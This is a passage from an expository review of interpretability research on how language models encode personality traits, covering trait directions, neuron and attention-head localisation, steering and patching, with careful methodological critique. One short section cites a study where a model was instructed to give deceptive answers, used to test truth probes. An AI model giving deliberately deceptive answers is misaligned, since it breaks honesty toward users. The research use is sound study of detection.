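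These results are for the best-matching layer in each model, and the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. When Hsu and colleagues used the sampled layer nearest to 60% of the way through each model, the match fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in Qwen 14B Instruct and from 0.42 to 0.29 in Qwen 7B Instruct, but stayed at 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct. The average change across all 14 models was only 0.035, but most of them had hardly any match to begin with. Choosing the best layer can't explain why the base models matched so poorly, since their best layers were chosen too.

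Controlling for similarity of wording reduced the mean Mantel correlation from 0.115 to 0.113. This average is again uninformative, but it is more useful to know that the correlation fell by no more than 0.03 in any single model. This control has the same weakness as the one for the models' answers, because ordinary text embeddings don't register opposites. In *semanticfa* (2026), a study of such embeddings, the cosines among 50 Big Five items were all positive, from 0.394 to 0.938. Such a measure is badly suited to explaining a matrix in which some traits go together and others exclude each other.

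The format of the prompts could also affect the match. In 18 of the 120 pairs, both subscales come from the same questionnaire and share its instructions, response range and place in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues note that subscales of the same questionnaire cluster together in both matrices. Some of the clustering in the network might come from this shared format, which researchers could check by measuring the match on only the other 102 pairs.

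The other concern is how the researchers handled reverse-worded items. Each Big Five subscale has two items, one of them reverse-worded. The researchers set both items of the target subscale to the top or bottom of the response range, but it is unclear from the paper whether they did this before or after reversing scores. If they set the raw answers, the "highly extraverted" person would strongly agree both with a statement about being outgoing and with one about being reserved. The resulting direction would then reflect a tendency to agree more than it would reflect extraversion. The published code should show which they did.

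Noise limits what the low values mean. For one steering experiment, Hsu and colleagues kept only directions with a reliability (agreement between separate estimates) of at least 0.3, which left 9 of the 16. The baselines they used to adjust the probe slopes, which they derived from these reliabilities, allow a rough comparison between models. They imply a reliability of between 0.5 and 0.75 for Qwen 14B Instruct, but only about 0.1 for Qwen 3B Instruct. Independent noise shrinks cosines in the same way as random error shrinks correlations between questionnaires:

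$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_i \, \rho_j}$$

If two trait directions each have a reliability of 0.1, a true cosine of −0.50 between them would appear as −0.05, and chance overlaps between noisy directions could easily hide it. The near-zero results for small models are therefore weak evidence of how those models arrange traits.

### Hundreds of traits of fictional characters

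*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the same models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with a much larger set of traits. The human data come from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. About 3.4 million people contributed 77 million ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings of each of 2,000 characters and correlated the traits across characters. In the resulting matrix, two traits are close if the same characters score high on both.

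To find trait directions in the model, the researchers wrote everyday scenarios in which people at the two ends of a scale would act differently. They then asked the model to respond as a particular character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". Ten scenarios, five characters and three attempts gave 150 responses for each end of a scale. Another model filtered out responses that didn't clearly express the intended trait, which left 385 traits with usable directions.

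The Mantel correlation was 0.77. Near-synonyms such as "kind" and "caring" could inflate it, because a model can give them similar directions without having learned much about people. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped traits linked by human correlations of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and removed all pairs within a group. The correlation across the remaining 79% of pairs was still 0.71. Agreement was highest for scales with clear consequences for behaviour, such as empath–psychopath (0.92), and very low for Coke–Pepsi (0.10), on which people may not share a firm impression.

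For each end of a scale, the researchers chose the five named characters with the most extreme human ratings. If two traits are strongly correlated in those ratings, many of the same characters will be at the extremes of both. The prompts for the two traits will then share many names, and the traits' directions may overlap for that reason alone. The model's matrix may therefore resemble the human one partly because of which characters the researchers chose.

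Geng and colleagues tested how much this matters on 220 traits that worked with every kind of prompt. The match was 0.775 with both the character and the trait, 0.707 with only the character, and 0.635 with only the trait. The trait-only match avoids this problem and is still high. However, the 220 traits leave out some of the least pleasant ones, because without a character to play, the model often failed to act out the harmful end of a scale. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had too few usable responses for that end.

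Even 0.635 is well above the 0.42 that the same model reached with the student data. Part of the reason may be that heroes and villains differ more than university students do, which makes the relations between traits stronger. The human ratings are also very stable, with matrices from two random halves of the respondents correlating at 0.998. Finally, Geng and colleagues filtered the model's responses, whereas Hsu and colleagues averaged all 200 in each condition, including any that didn't reflect the profile.

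Earlier work had found similar structure in models' outputs. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability a model assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of a story's author. Five factors accounted for 74.3% of the variance and roughly corresponded to the Big Five. But GPT-4 had written the 208 stories to fit 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits, so the five factors were built into the material. The result shows that models can detect these factors, but it doesn't show that they would divide personality this way on their own.

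### Could one good-bad axis produce the match?

In people, desirable traits tend to go together. In the three-trait example, suppose the directions encoded only that loneliness is bad and life satisfaction and extraversion are good. The cosines would be −1, −1 and 1, and the Mantel correlation would be 0.99. With more traits, desirability alone would match the human pattern less closely, but it could still account for much of a match.

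Geng and colleagues looked for the main axes along which their 385 trait directions vary. The largest, with 37% of the variance, separates traits such as knowledgeable from traits such as ignorant, and they interpret it as competence. The next, with 22%, separates warm from cold and kind from cruel. In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan found a similar pair of evaluative axes in people's impressions of personality, which they called intellectual good-bad and social good-bad.

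Two checks by Geng and colleagues bear on whether the match comes mainly from a good-bad axis. First, they subtracted the average of all the directions, which hardly changed the match. This would be expected even if a good-bad axis dominated. The choice of which end of a scale counts as positive is arbitrary, so some directions run from good to bad and others from bad to good, and the axis largely cancels out of the average. Second, they removed the competence axis from every direction, which lowered the match from 0.765 to 0.61. But the warmth axis, which also separates good from bad, remained. Removing both axes would show how much of the match depends on evaluation.

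Still, the two axes are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. With only one axis, a network couldn't distinguish someone kind but foolish from someone cruel but brilliant. The directions also vary in many smaller ways, and it takes 21 axes to account for 90% of their variance.

The objection applies more strongly to the student data, because several of the 16 subscales measure well-being or distress, and a good-bad axis would reproduce many of the relations between them. Researchers could test for this with only 16 average ratings of how desirable people consider a high score on each subscale. They would multiply the ratings for each pair of subscales and control for the resulting matrix when measuring the match, as they did for wording.

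In instruct models, the axis may represent resemblance to the Assistant, which is slightly different from goodness. Lu and colleagues interpret the main axis among their trait directions this way. It runs from agreeable to antagonistic in Llama and from calm to reactive in Gemma and Qwen. Training a model to be a helpful Assistant might strengthen this axis. Because Assistant-like traits are mostly desirable, the match with human correlations could then improve without the model learning anything more specific about people. Hsu and colleagues suggest a less deflationary explanation, that training on human preferences and consistent roles organises trait information already present in the base model. No experiment directly supports either explanation.

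Some small models seem to distinguish good from bad. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a search for an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in 14 language models. The axis correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of pleasantness in all six sizes of Qwen3, but was too weak to detect in three older small models. Those reported results don't include the Qwen 2.5 models that Hsu and colleagues tested, which are a generation older than Qwen3, so it is uncertain whether the small ones have such an axis. If they do, their near-zero Mantel correlations are more likely due to noisy directions than to a complete lack of structure.

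### How the method shapes the angles

Cosines and correlations measure different things, and it isn't obvious that they should agree. Suppose a network stores each person as a point x and computes the person's score on trait i as dᵢ · x. If C is the covariance matrix of the stored points, the correlation between two scores across people is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{d_i^{\top} C \, d_j}{\sqrt{(d_i^{\top} C \, d_i)(d_j^{\top} C \, d_j)}}$$

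The correlation between two traits equals the cosine of the angle between their directions in the network if people are spread equally and independently in all directions. Otherwise, it also depends on where the network places people.

For example, let two traits correlate at 0.5 in people, and let a network record each trait along its own axis, with the axes at right angles. There are at least three ways to compute the directions:

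- A regression that predicts each trait from the activations recovers the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.
- If researchers compare people who are high and low on one trait, the groups also differ half as much on the other. The directions are proportional to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8.
- If they vary one trait and fill in the other at random, the directions are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

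So one network can yield a cosine of 0 or 0.8 for traits that correlate at 0.5, depending on the method.

Published results differ as this arithmetic predicts. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to predict the scores from its activations. The resulting five directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, subtracted the average activations for texts labelled low on a trait from the average for texts labelled high, and concluded that the traits share a low-dimensional subspace. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

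A model could do very well on the cross-persona task and still have a low Mantel correlation. In the loneliness example, the task prompt contains only the loneliness answers, and the model has to infer life satisfaction. The prompts used to compute the directions also contain life-satisfaction answers, filled in at random. A model that took every answer at face value would have no reason to infer dissatisfaction from loneliness in those prompts, so the two directions could be at right angles. A high Mantel correlation, by contrast, suggests that loneliness affects what the model writes about a person's general contentment even when the profile already covers it. Computing the directions from prompts with only one questionnaire would come closer to the task that the directions are supposed to explain.

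### Do base models lack the structure?

Judging by their answers, the base models probably have at least some trait structure. Qwen 14B Base reproduced much of the human correlation pattern in the cross-persona task, with a slope of 1.28. Its Mantel correlation was only 0.13, but it must have some way of relating traits to one another, even if these directions don't show it.

A simpler explanation is that the base models didn't play the person in the prompt. An instruct model answers the question about weekends as the person described, but a base model may continue with another question or drift to a different subject. The directions come from activations averaged over the text the model writes, so text that doesn't express the profile adds noise to them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, changed the method for this reason.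 They described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and asked what Alex would do in a situation. They also discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

With these changes, they found directions for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour in the base model OLMo-3 7B. The directions became usable within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and even these early versions could steer the finished instruct model, though they were quite different from the final directions (cosines of about 0.3). Four traits are too few to compare with a human correlation matrix, but the results show that trait directions can exist without instruction training.

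Lu and colleagues more directly separated how a model writes from how it processes text. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B texts that the instruct version had written as various characters. For each character, the two versions' average activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99. These averages can share a large component across all characters, so the main axes of variation, computed after subtracting the overall mean, are more informative. The first three axes had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the versions. The two versions therefore arrange characters in much the same way when they process the same text.

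Models' outputs support the same conclusion. Suh and colleagues used the models' adjective probabilities to predict whether each story's author was high or low on the Big Five traits. With a method that needs no training labels, Llama 3 8B was right 75.0% of the time in its base version and 69.0% in its instruct version. The base version did better in three of four base-instruct pairs with this method, and in all four with a trained regression.

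Together, these studies make it more likely that the method fails on base models than that base models lack the structure. Hsu and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusion to what this test detects. They could follow Lu and colleagues and have Qwen 14B Base read the 6,400 answers that Qwen 14B Instruct wrote. If the Mantel correlation rose from 0.13 to near 0.66, the two versions would differ mainly in how they write answers from a profile.

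That outcome would also weaken the interpretation of the instruct models' result. If any capable model shows the same geometry when it reads the answers, the geometry may come from the content of the text, because stories about lonely people's weekends resemble stories about dissatisfied people's weekends. Writing those stories would still require enough information about people, but the directions wouldn't be evidence that the model forms a trait estimate before it writes. Computing directions from ordinary text embeddings of the same answers would be a useful baseline.

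### Differences between people

The human matrix describes how people differ from one another, and such relations need not hold within any one person. For instance, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defends the view that latent traits can be real causes of questionnaire answers, but argues that a model fitted to differences between people supports this only as an explanation of why people differ. Such a model doesn't show that the same trait operates as a mechanism inside each person, so five factors can describe a population even if no individual's mind contains five corresponding quantities.

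The same restriction applies to language models. The directions come from comparing simulated people who are high on a trait with others who are low on it, so a match with the human matrix suggests that the network has learned which traits tend to occur together in a population. A match doesn't imply that the model itself is lonely or extraverted, or that its default character has a personality with this structure.

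The human matrix also measures different things in the two studies. Geng and colleagues note that their ratings capture shared impressions of characters, not their true dispositions. Two halves of the raters can agree almost perfectly and still share the same misconceptions. Shweder and D'Andrade, two anthropologists, argued in 1980 that personality ratings made from memory partly reflect which trait words people consider similar in meaning, and overstate how often the corresponding behaviours occur together. A model trained on text could easily learn the same assumptions about which traits go together, and would then match the ratings better than actual behaviour. The students' scores are self-reports, which come closer to measuring how people actually differ but still depend on how they see themselves.

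Psychologists also disagree about whether correlated answers need a common cause. In the network models that Borsboom and colleagues later developed, symptoms and habits affect one another directly. Loneliness might disturb someone's sleep, and poor sleep might lower their mood, without a single underlying quantity producing all three. Such a network can generate much the same correlations as a latent trait. Deciding whether a language model uses separate links or a single trait estimate is a similar problem, and a high Mantel correlation doesn't resolve it.

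Hsu and colleagues computed the directions from artificial profiles rather than real students' answers. Each profile has one subscale at an extreme and random answers everywhere else, a combination that hardly any student would give. Even if the 16 traits were arranged in a network exactly as they are in people, the network could still estimate a particular student's loneliness incorrectly.

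## Which layers, neurons and attention heads carry information about traits?

A trait direction describes the residual stream as a whole, so it doesn't show which parts of the network put the information there. If a few neurons or attention heads supplied most of it, researchers could follow the student's loneliness answers through them to the life-satisfaction rating. That would be much harder if thousands of components each contributed a little.

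### Sorting questionnaire items by trait

Harada and Hamada ran one of the most detailed searches of this kind. In their task, the model names the trait that a BFI-2 item belongs to, and the prompt lists the five possible answers. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer, using the last token's activations after that layer. Because there are only 60 items, they used leave-one-out testing, in which the probe classifies each item after training on the other 59.

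The probes were accurate from about a fifth of the way through the network, which is around layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy also rose steeply in the early layers of Gemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and models with 2 or 3 billion parameters had very similar curves.

The early rise may reflect little more than vocabulary. The BFI-2 divides its traits into 15 narrower facets, such as sociability, with four items each. When the researchers leave out one sociability item, the other three are still in the training data, and the probe can succeed because the left-out item resembles them. Leaving out a whole facet at a time would be a stricter test.

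Harada and Hamada also plotted the activations in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar points close together. The five groups overlapped more in later layers, even though the probes could still tell them apart. Visible separation and probe accuracy can therefore change in opposite directions with depth.

### Neurons that respond to one trait

Llama 3 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. To find the ones that respond to a particular trait, Harada and Hamada ordered the 60 items by how strongly each neuron responded, then checked whether the trait's items came first. They scored each order by its average precision:

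$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Here n is the number of items that belong to the trait and r_k is the position of the k-th of them. For a trait with three items in positions 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. It would be 1 if the items took the first three positions. Each BFI-2 trait has 12 items, and a random order gives about 0.25 on average.

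The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait cluster in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons for agreeableness are common in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness mostly appear later. Harada and Hamada note that the early agreeableness neurons would fit with instruction training, which rewards cooperative answers. They studied only instruct models, so comparing these with base models would be a way to check.

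With 459,000 neurons and only 60 items, some neurons will separate the traits by chance, so a place in the top 1,000 doesn't prove that a neuron is selective. Repeating the search with shuffled trait labels would show how high the scores get by chance alone. The two bands suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation, because accidental matches would probably be spread more evenly over the layers.

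Harada and Hamada also compared the top 10% of neurons for each pair of traits and found far less overlap than between random sets of the same size. They conclude that largely separate groups of neurons represent the traits. But their scoring method makes a low overlap likely. If all 12 extraversion items rank first for a neuron, the agreeableness items can at best take positions 13 to 24, which gives an average precision of 0.33. A neuron that responds strongly to both traits and weakly to the other three therefore can't get a top score for both. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method doesn't look for neurons that respond to combinations of traits.

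The overlaps also don't match the correlations between traits in people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to correlate in people but share relatively few neurons, while extraversion shares comparatively many with several other traits.

### Changing the selective neurons

Harada and Hamada then altered the neurons' activations while the model ran, at layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. For a target trait, they took the most selective 30% of the layer's neurons, about 4,300, and set each to a very high value (the 99th percentile of its activations for that trait's items). They could also set the neurons for the item's true trait to very low values. They intervened only on items that the probe had classified correctly.

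Raising only the target trait's neurons often changed the probe's label to the target trait and rarely to any other. Lowering only the true trait's neurons mostly produced wrong labels other than the target, which appeared about a quarter as often as the other three wrong traits combined. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly, the target would have appeared a third as often, so lowering seems to remove evidence for the true trait without favouring the target. Doing both worked best, and for some traits the probe then chose the target in more than 80% of cases.

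This success rate is less impressive than it looks, because each neuron adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by the neuron's output a, to the residual stream. If w is the probe's weights for the target trait, the intervention changes its score by

$$\Delta(w \cdot h) = \sum_j \Delta a_j \,(w \cdot v_j)$$

Harada and Hamada used the same 60 items and labels to select the neurons and to train the probe. Pushing thousands of these neurons to extreme values is therefore very likely to move the probe's score in the intended direction. They see the high success rates as a possible sign that linear probes are fragile. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful control.

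The model's own answers were harder to change. When the researchers altered 30% of the network's neurons, or about 138,000, the model switched to the target label in at most about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, unintended changes were about as common as intended ones, and the model often answered "extraversion" instead. The effects were smaller for conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

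When the researchers altered only the neurons in layer 16, their success rate in changing the model's answers was close to zero, although they had easily changed the probe's label by altering the same layer. Later attention heads may bring in information about the statement again from earlier tokens, or the probe may detect something the model hardly uses when it chooses a label.

### From an item's trait to a person's trait

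The neurons that sort items needn't be the ones that estimate a person's trait. The BFI-2 contains both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", and the correct label for both is extraversion:

| Statement | Person's answer | Trait of the item | What it suggests about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | Agree | Extraversion | More extraverted |
| Is talkative | Disagree | Extraversion | Less extraverted |
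| Tends to be quiet | Agree | Extraversion | Less extraverted |
| Tends to be quiet | Disagree | Extraversion | More extraverted |

A neuron that helps sort items has to track the third column, which is the same in every row, while one that helps estimate a person's trait has to track the last column, which depends on both the wording and the answer. The prompts in Harada and Hamada's experiments contain no answers, so their method could find the second kind of neuron only by chance. Researchers could test the selected neurons on the Taiwanese students' Big Five answers to see whether their activations also track the last column.

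### Early or late layers?

Other studies locate personality deeper in the network. Harada and Hamada attribute the difference to the task, since recognizing what a statement is about may require less processing than answering in a way that fits a personality. This is plausible, but judging from the published numbers, part of the disagreement seems to come from how the studies measure depth.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, told 11 models to answer questions with a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable personality. They trained linear probes at each layer to identify the assigned personality and measured how much the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

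$$I(R \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

With three equally common personalities, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the averages from Ju and colleagues as percentages of this maximum.

| Layers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Base | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 38% | 37% | 52% | 46% |
| 4–7 | 80% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| 8–11 | 95% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
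| 12–15 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| 16–19 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 20–23 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers, but probes can already read most of the information in layers 4 to 7. Harada and Hamada's probes also became accurate in those layers. In both studies, the prompt names the traits, so a probe in Ju and colleagues' experiment could do well by detecting the requested personality before the model has computed how such a person would answer.

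In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements that either fit a description, such as being extraverted, or didn't. For example, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" fits extraversion, while "I am quiet and don't socialize much" doesn't. They found large differences between the two groups of statements only in the last third of the layers. The models only read the statements, so having to produce behaviour that fits a personality can't explain why the differences appear so late.

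The choice of measure probably matters more here. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 0.40 near the start of the network to 27.57 in the last layer. But activations generally get larger as each layer adds to the residual stream, so distances can grow without the groups becoming easier to tell apart. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and isn't affected by overall size, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79 (1 is perfect separation), which suggests the groups were already moderately separate near the start.

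Even so, separation increased with depth in Cintas and colleagues' study, whereas Harada and Hamada's five groups became more mixed. The studies used different methods to reduce the number of dimensions, and they also grouped the statements differently. Cintas and colleagues separated statements that fit extraversion from ones that don't, such as the one about being quiet, while Harada and Hamada put talkative and quiet in the same group. Both results would make sense if networks represent a statement's topic in early layers and separate the two ends of a trait more and more clearly in later ones. Applying both groupings to the same BFI-2 activations would test this explanation.

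To estimate a student's trait, the network must also combine many answers and make the result available at the last token. Poonia and Jain, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a possible sequence for assigned personas. Early MLP layers turn the words that describe the persona into richer representations, which attention heads in the middle layers use to shape the answer. If questionnaire answers are processed similarly, the meaning of each answer should be readable at its own position in early layers, and a combined estimate should reach the last token in later layers. Hsu and colleagues selected layers between about a third and two thirds of the way through each model for their probes, but the probes may be reading stored answers instead of a combined estimate, so they don't show where the answers are combined.

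Models may carry information about different traits at different depths. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) cite Dan and colleagues (2026) as finding that traits rely on circuits (groups of connected components) of different sizes and at different depths, and that persona information is concentrated in layers 12 to 20. Xu and colleagues chose layers from this range for their study of about 2,000 personas and got the best results in layers 12 to 16. They didn't consider layers outside the range, so their results don't independently confirm that persona information is concentrated there.

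### Selecting neurons and heads by behaviour

Researchers who want to change a model's personality usually look for components that are active when it behaves in a certain way. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had models answer 180,000 questions about everyday situations, about 36,000 per Big Five trait, with prompts describing a person at one end of the trait or the other. For each MLP neuron, they calculated the share of generated tokens for which it was active under each type of prompt, and they selected the neuron if the two shares differed by more than 10 percentage points. For example, a neuron active for 60% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 45% in introverted ones would count as an extraversion neuron.

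This gave around 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama 3 8B, or about 4% of the total. To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues increased the activations of extraversion neurons and capped those of introversion neurons at zero. They boosted neurons with larger differences more, so a neuron with a 30-point difference received about twice the boost of one with a 10-point difference, relative to each neuron's normal range. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the answers showed each end of the trait, from 1 to 5. The two ratings added up to 9.43 out of 10 on average, the same as when the prompt included a detailed personality description.

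Most of the selected neurons are in the deeper layers, but changing neurons in the middle layers had the largest effect. The number of trait-related neurons in a layer is therefore a poor predictor of the layer's influence. Changing one layer, or five consecutive layers, was less effective than changing all of them.

Some of the 20,000 neurons may have little to do with personality. Extraverted and introverted answers differ in topic and vocabulary, so a neuron that responds to words about parties could pass the 10-point threshold. Activating the neuroticism neurons also reduced accuracy on a common-sense knowledge test from 76.5% to 69.5%, although Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's more anxious and less confident answers. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues also question whether all the neurons that such methods modify are directly related to personality.

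Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, searched attention heads for information about traits. Their data contained the answers of 307,313 people to a 120-item and a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. For each person they wanted a model to imitate, they presented statements from the shorter questionnaire, asked whether the person agreed, and added "Yes" or "No" as the answer. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish positive from negative examples, using 60% for training and 40% for testing. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in the direction the probes had learned, trying different strengths to find the best.

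The number of heads involved is probably small. Zhu and colleagues say they need to store only about 1,000 numbers, which at 128 numbers per head would be around eight of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. They tested the method on 300 representative people. For each of five traits, they averaged the distance between the model's answers and the person's on a five-point scale, then added up the five averages. The total error was 4.41 with their method (about 0.9 points per answer) and 5.96 when they put examples of the person's answers in the prompt (about 1.2 points per answer).

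However, the 300-item questionnaire includes the 120 items from the shorter one, so part of the test repeats material used to adjust the model. The selection method could also pick a head simply because it responds to the last word, if all positive examples end with "Yes" and all negative ones with "No". Such heads may control agreement with statements in general, which would help with a questionnaire but less with other behaviour. In Deng and colleagues' test with open-ended answers, the attention-head method scored only 6.93 out of 10, which is consistent with this explanation.

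### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which psychologists also measure with questionnaires. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each foundation in seven base models and their instruct versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They contrasted about 200 short scenarios about each foundation with scenarios about the other foundations or ordinary social norms.

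Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, relevant posts scored higher along the direction than irrelevant ones, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the low end, they report that a relevant post outranks an irrelevant one more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. This shows that base models contain some of the information, but hardly that the foundations are "highly separable".

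Yu and colleagues had models read finished scenarios rather than write as someone else. They found directions in base models this way, which adds to the evidence that Hsu and colleagues' method missed some structure in the base models they tested. However, directions can exist without being arranged the way traits are in people. Instruction training had no consistent effect on the moral directions. It strengthened the direction for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened the directions for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B.

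Yu and colleagues compared the moral directions with sparse autoencoder features to see where the directions have recognizable components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a set of directions, called features, so that it can rebuild each activation from only a few of them. The similarity peaked in layers 15 to 19 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, in early and late layers in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and at the end of the network in Qwen3 30B. The layer where a construct is easiest to find therefore depends on the model as well as the construct, so layers 16 to 19, where Harada and Hamada found one of their bands in Llama, may have no special role in Qwen.

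Adding the moral directions to the activations changed the models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. At each model's best layer, the relevant score rose almost in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 cases. Combining only the ten most similar autoencoder features for each foundation worked at least as well as the full direction in 17 of 20 cases. Yu and colleagues describe moral concepts as "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled".

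### A few dedicated parts or many?

The evidence favours the view that information about traits is spread across many neurons. Harada and Hamada altered 30% of all MLP neurons and controlled at most about half of the model's labels, while altering one layer had almost no effect. Deng and colleagues got their best results by changing thousands of neurons across all layers. These numbers depend on the researchers' thresholds, and a better selection might need fewer neurons, but neither study found a small, localised group that was sufficient.

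Cintas and colleagues' results also suggest that the representations of different traits partly overlap. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, 312 of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream were distinctive for all of the Big Five traits, while each trait had between 62 and 209 that were distinctive for it alone. For the five ethical views they tested, such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, 719 were distinctive for all five. Some of the shared numbers may reflect general properties of statements that fit a description, such as how positive they sound, rather than anything specific to personality.

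The strongest evidence that a few dedicated components carry trait information comes from attention heads. *Steering at the Source* reports that only three heads govern a model's persona and style, and that intervening on them changes its behaviour while keeping the text more coherent than intervening on the whole residual stream does. This is compatible with distributed coding in neurons, because a few heads could carry information about a persona to the position where the model answers even if many neurons are needed to compute it. Also, heads that affect persona and style in general aren't dedicated to extraversion or loneliness in particular.

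Similarly, the success of ten autoencoder features doesn't show that only ten neurons matter, because each feature is a direction in the residual stream that thousands of neurons can contribute to. If 4,000 neurons each added a small amount along the same direction, a researcher could reproduce their combined effect by adding a single vector. A trait estimate could therefore be one number along one direction and still depend on neurons in many layers.

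There may also be more such directions than the usual personality frameworks assume. Xu and colleagues estimated that differences between their 2,000 personas occupy 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. Similarly, 21 axes accounted for 90% of the variance in Geng and colleagues' trait directions. But Xu and colleagues' personas also differed in profession and values, so the extra dimensions may not all be personality traits.

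The components that carry information about a trait may change with the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona it has adopted. Most searches for trait components use the default Assistant or personas at the extreme ends of a trait, so the neurons and heads they find may not be the ones that matter when a model answers as a less extreme persona, such as a moderately lonely student.

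## Do the model's answers depend on its trait representations?

Even neurons and directions that represent a trait might play no part in the model's answer. For example, a probe may detect a student's loneliness from activations that the model never uses when it rates life satisfaction. To find out whether the model uses these activations, researchers have to change them while the model runs and see whether its answer changes.

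### Readable information that has no effect

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, some of the information that probes find is "leftover" from earlier processing. Leftovers are likely in a transformer because a layer's contribution stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example using a small transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets. A probe's estimates of each position's nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth information from the residual stream didn't lower accuracy on the harder test sequences, but interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the same information helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. A null result therefore applies only to the place where researchers intervened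 and the behaviour they measured.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that align with a probe with those that affect a model's answers. The researchers instructed Gemma 2 9B to give deceptive true-or-false answers to factual statements. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they align with an existing linear probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller.

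### What steering, ablation and patching measure

Steering adds a direction to the activations. Ablation removes all or part of an activation, for example by setting it to zero or deleting its component along a direction. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) zeroes one token's activation to test whether it is necessary, and zeroes all the others to test whether it is sufficient. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classifies this method as a variant of causal mediation analysis.

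*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) distinguishes steering, in which researchers impose a change within one prompt, from patching, in which they take a difference that the network itself produced and transfer it between prompts. The change imposed by steering may be far larger than any difference between real students.

A linear example shows why this matters. Let Δh be the difference between the activations of a lonely and a contented student, d a loneliness direction of length 1, and u the effect of each part of the activation on the life-satisfaction rating. The difference between the two ratings is then

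$$u \cdot \Delta h = (u \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta h) + u \cdot \big(\Delta h - (d \cdot \Delta h)\,d\big)$$

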